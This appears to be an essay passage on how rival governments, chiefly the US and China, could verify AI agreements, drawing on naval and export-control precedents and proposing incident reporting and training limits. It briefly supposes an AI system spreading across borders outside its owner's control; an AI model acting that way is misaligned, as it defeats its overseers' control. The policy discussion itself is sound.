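Rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if cheating gains them little or if each would notice the other's cheating at once. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships that met at sea, such as not pointing guns at each other or simulating attacks. Each captain could see whether the other obeyed, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The American-Chinese truce on export controls works similarly. Both sides publish their regulations, so each can tell whether the other has complied and retaliate quickly if it has not.

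An AI incident channel could survive on the same basis if the two governments agreed on a short list of events to report, such as an AI system spreading across a border outside its owner's control. The affected country would often discover such an event anyway, and could then tell whether the other had warned it. The nuclear statement should last too, and the two governments could extend it to rule out automatic retaliation. A promise not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems would protect both countries, but it would be harder to rely on because programs for spying and for attack can look the same until someone uses them.

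A broad rule requiring human control of weapons is unlikely to succeed. Jamming cuts drones off from their operators, which gives both sides in a war a reason to break the rule, and the victim of a drone usually can't tell whether a person approved the attack. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people would define more clearly what is forbidden, and it could survive among countries that don't expect to need them.

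Limits on training would do the most to reduce the danger of an uncontrollable AI, but they would also be the most vulnerable to distrust. They would require inspectors inside American companies, a chip register that covers Chinese factories, and verification methods that rivals have never tested on each other. Governments would have to set these up before they thought a breakthrough was near, because at that point a short period of successful cheating could decide the contest. They could start with a trial at one data centre in each country, using an old model whose secrets no longer matter.
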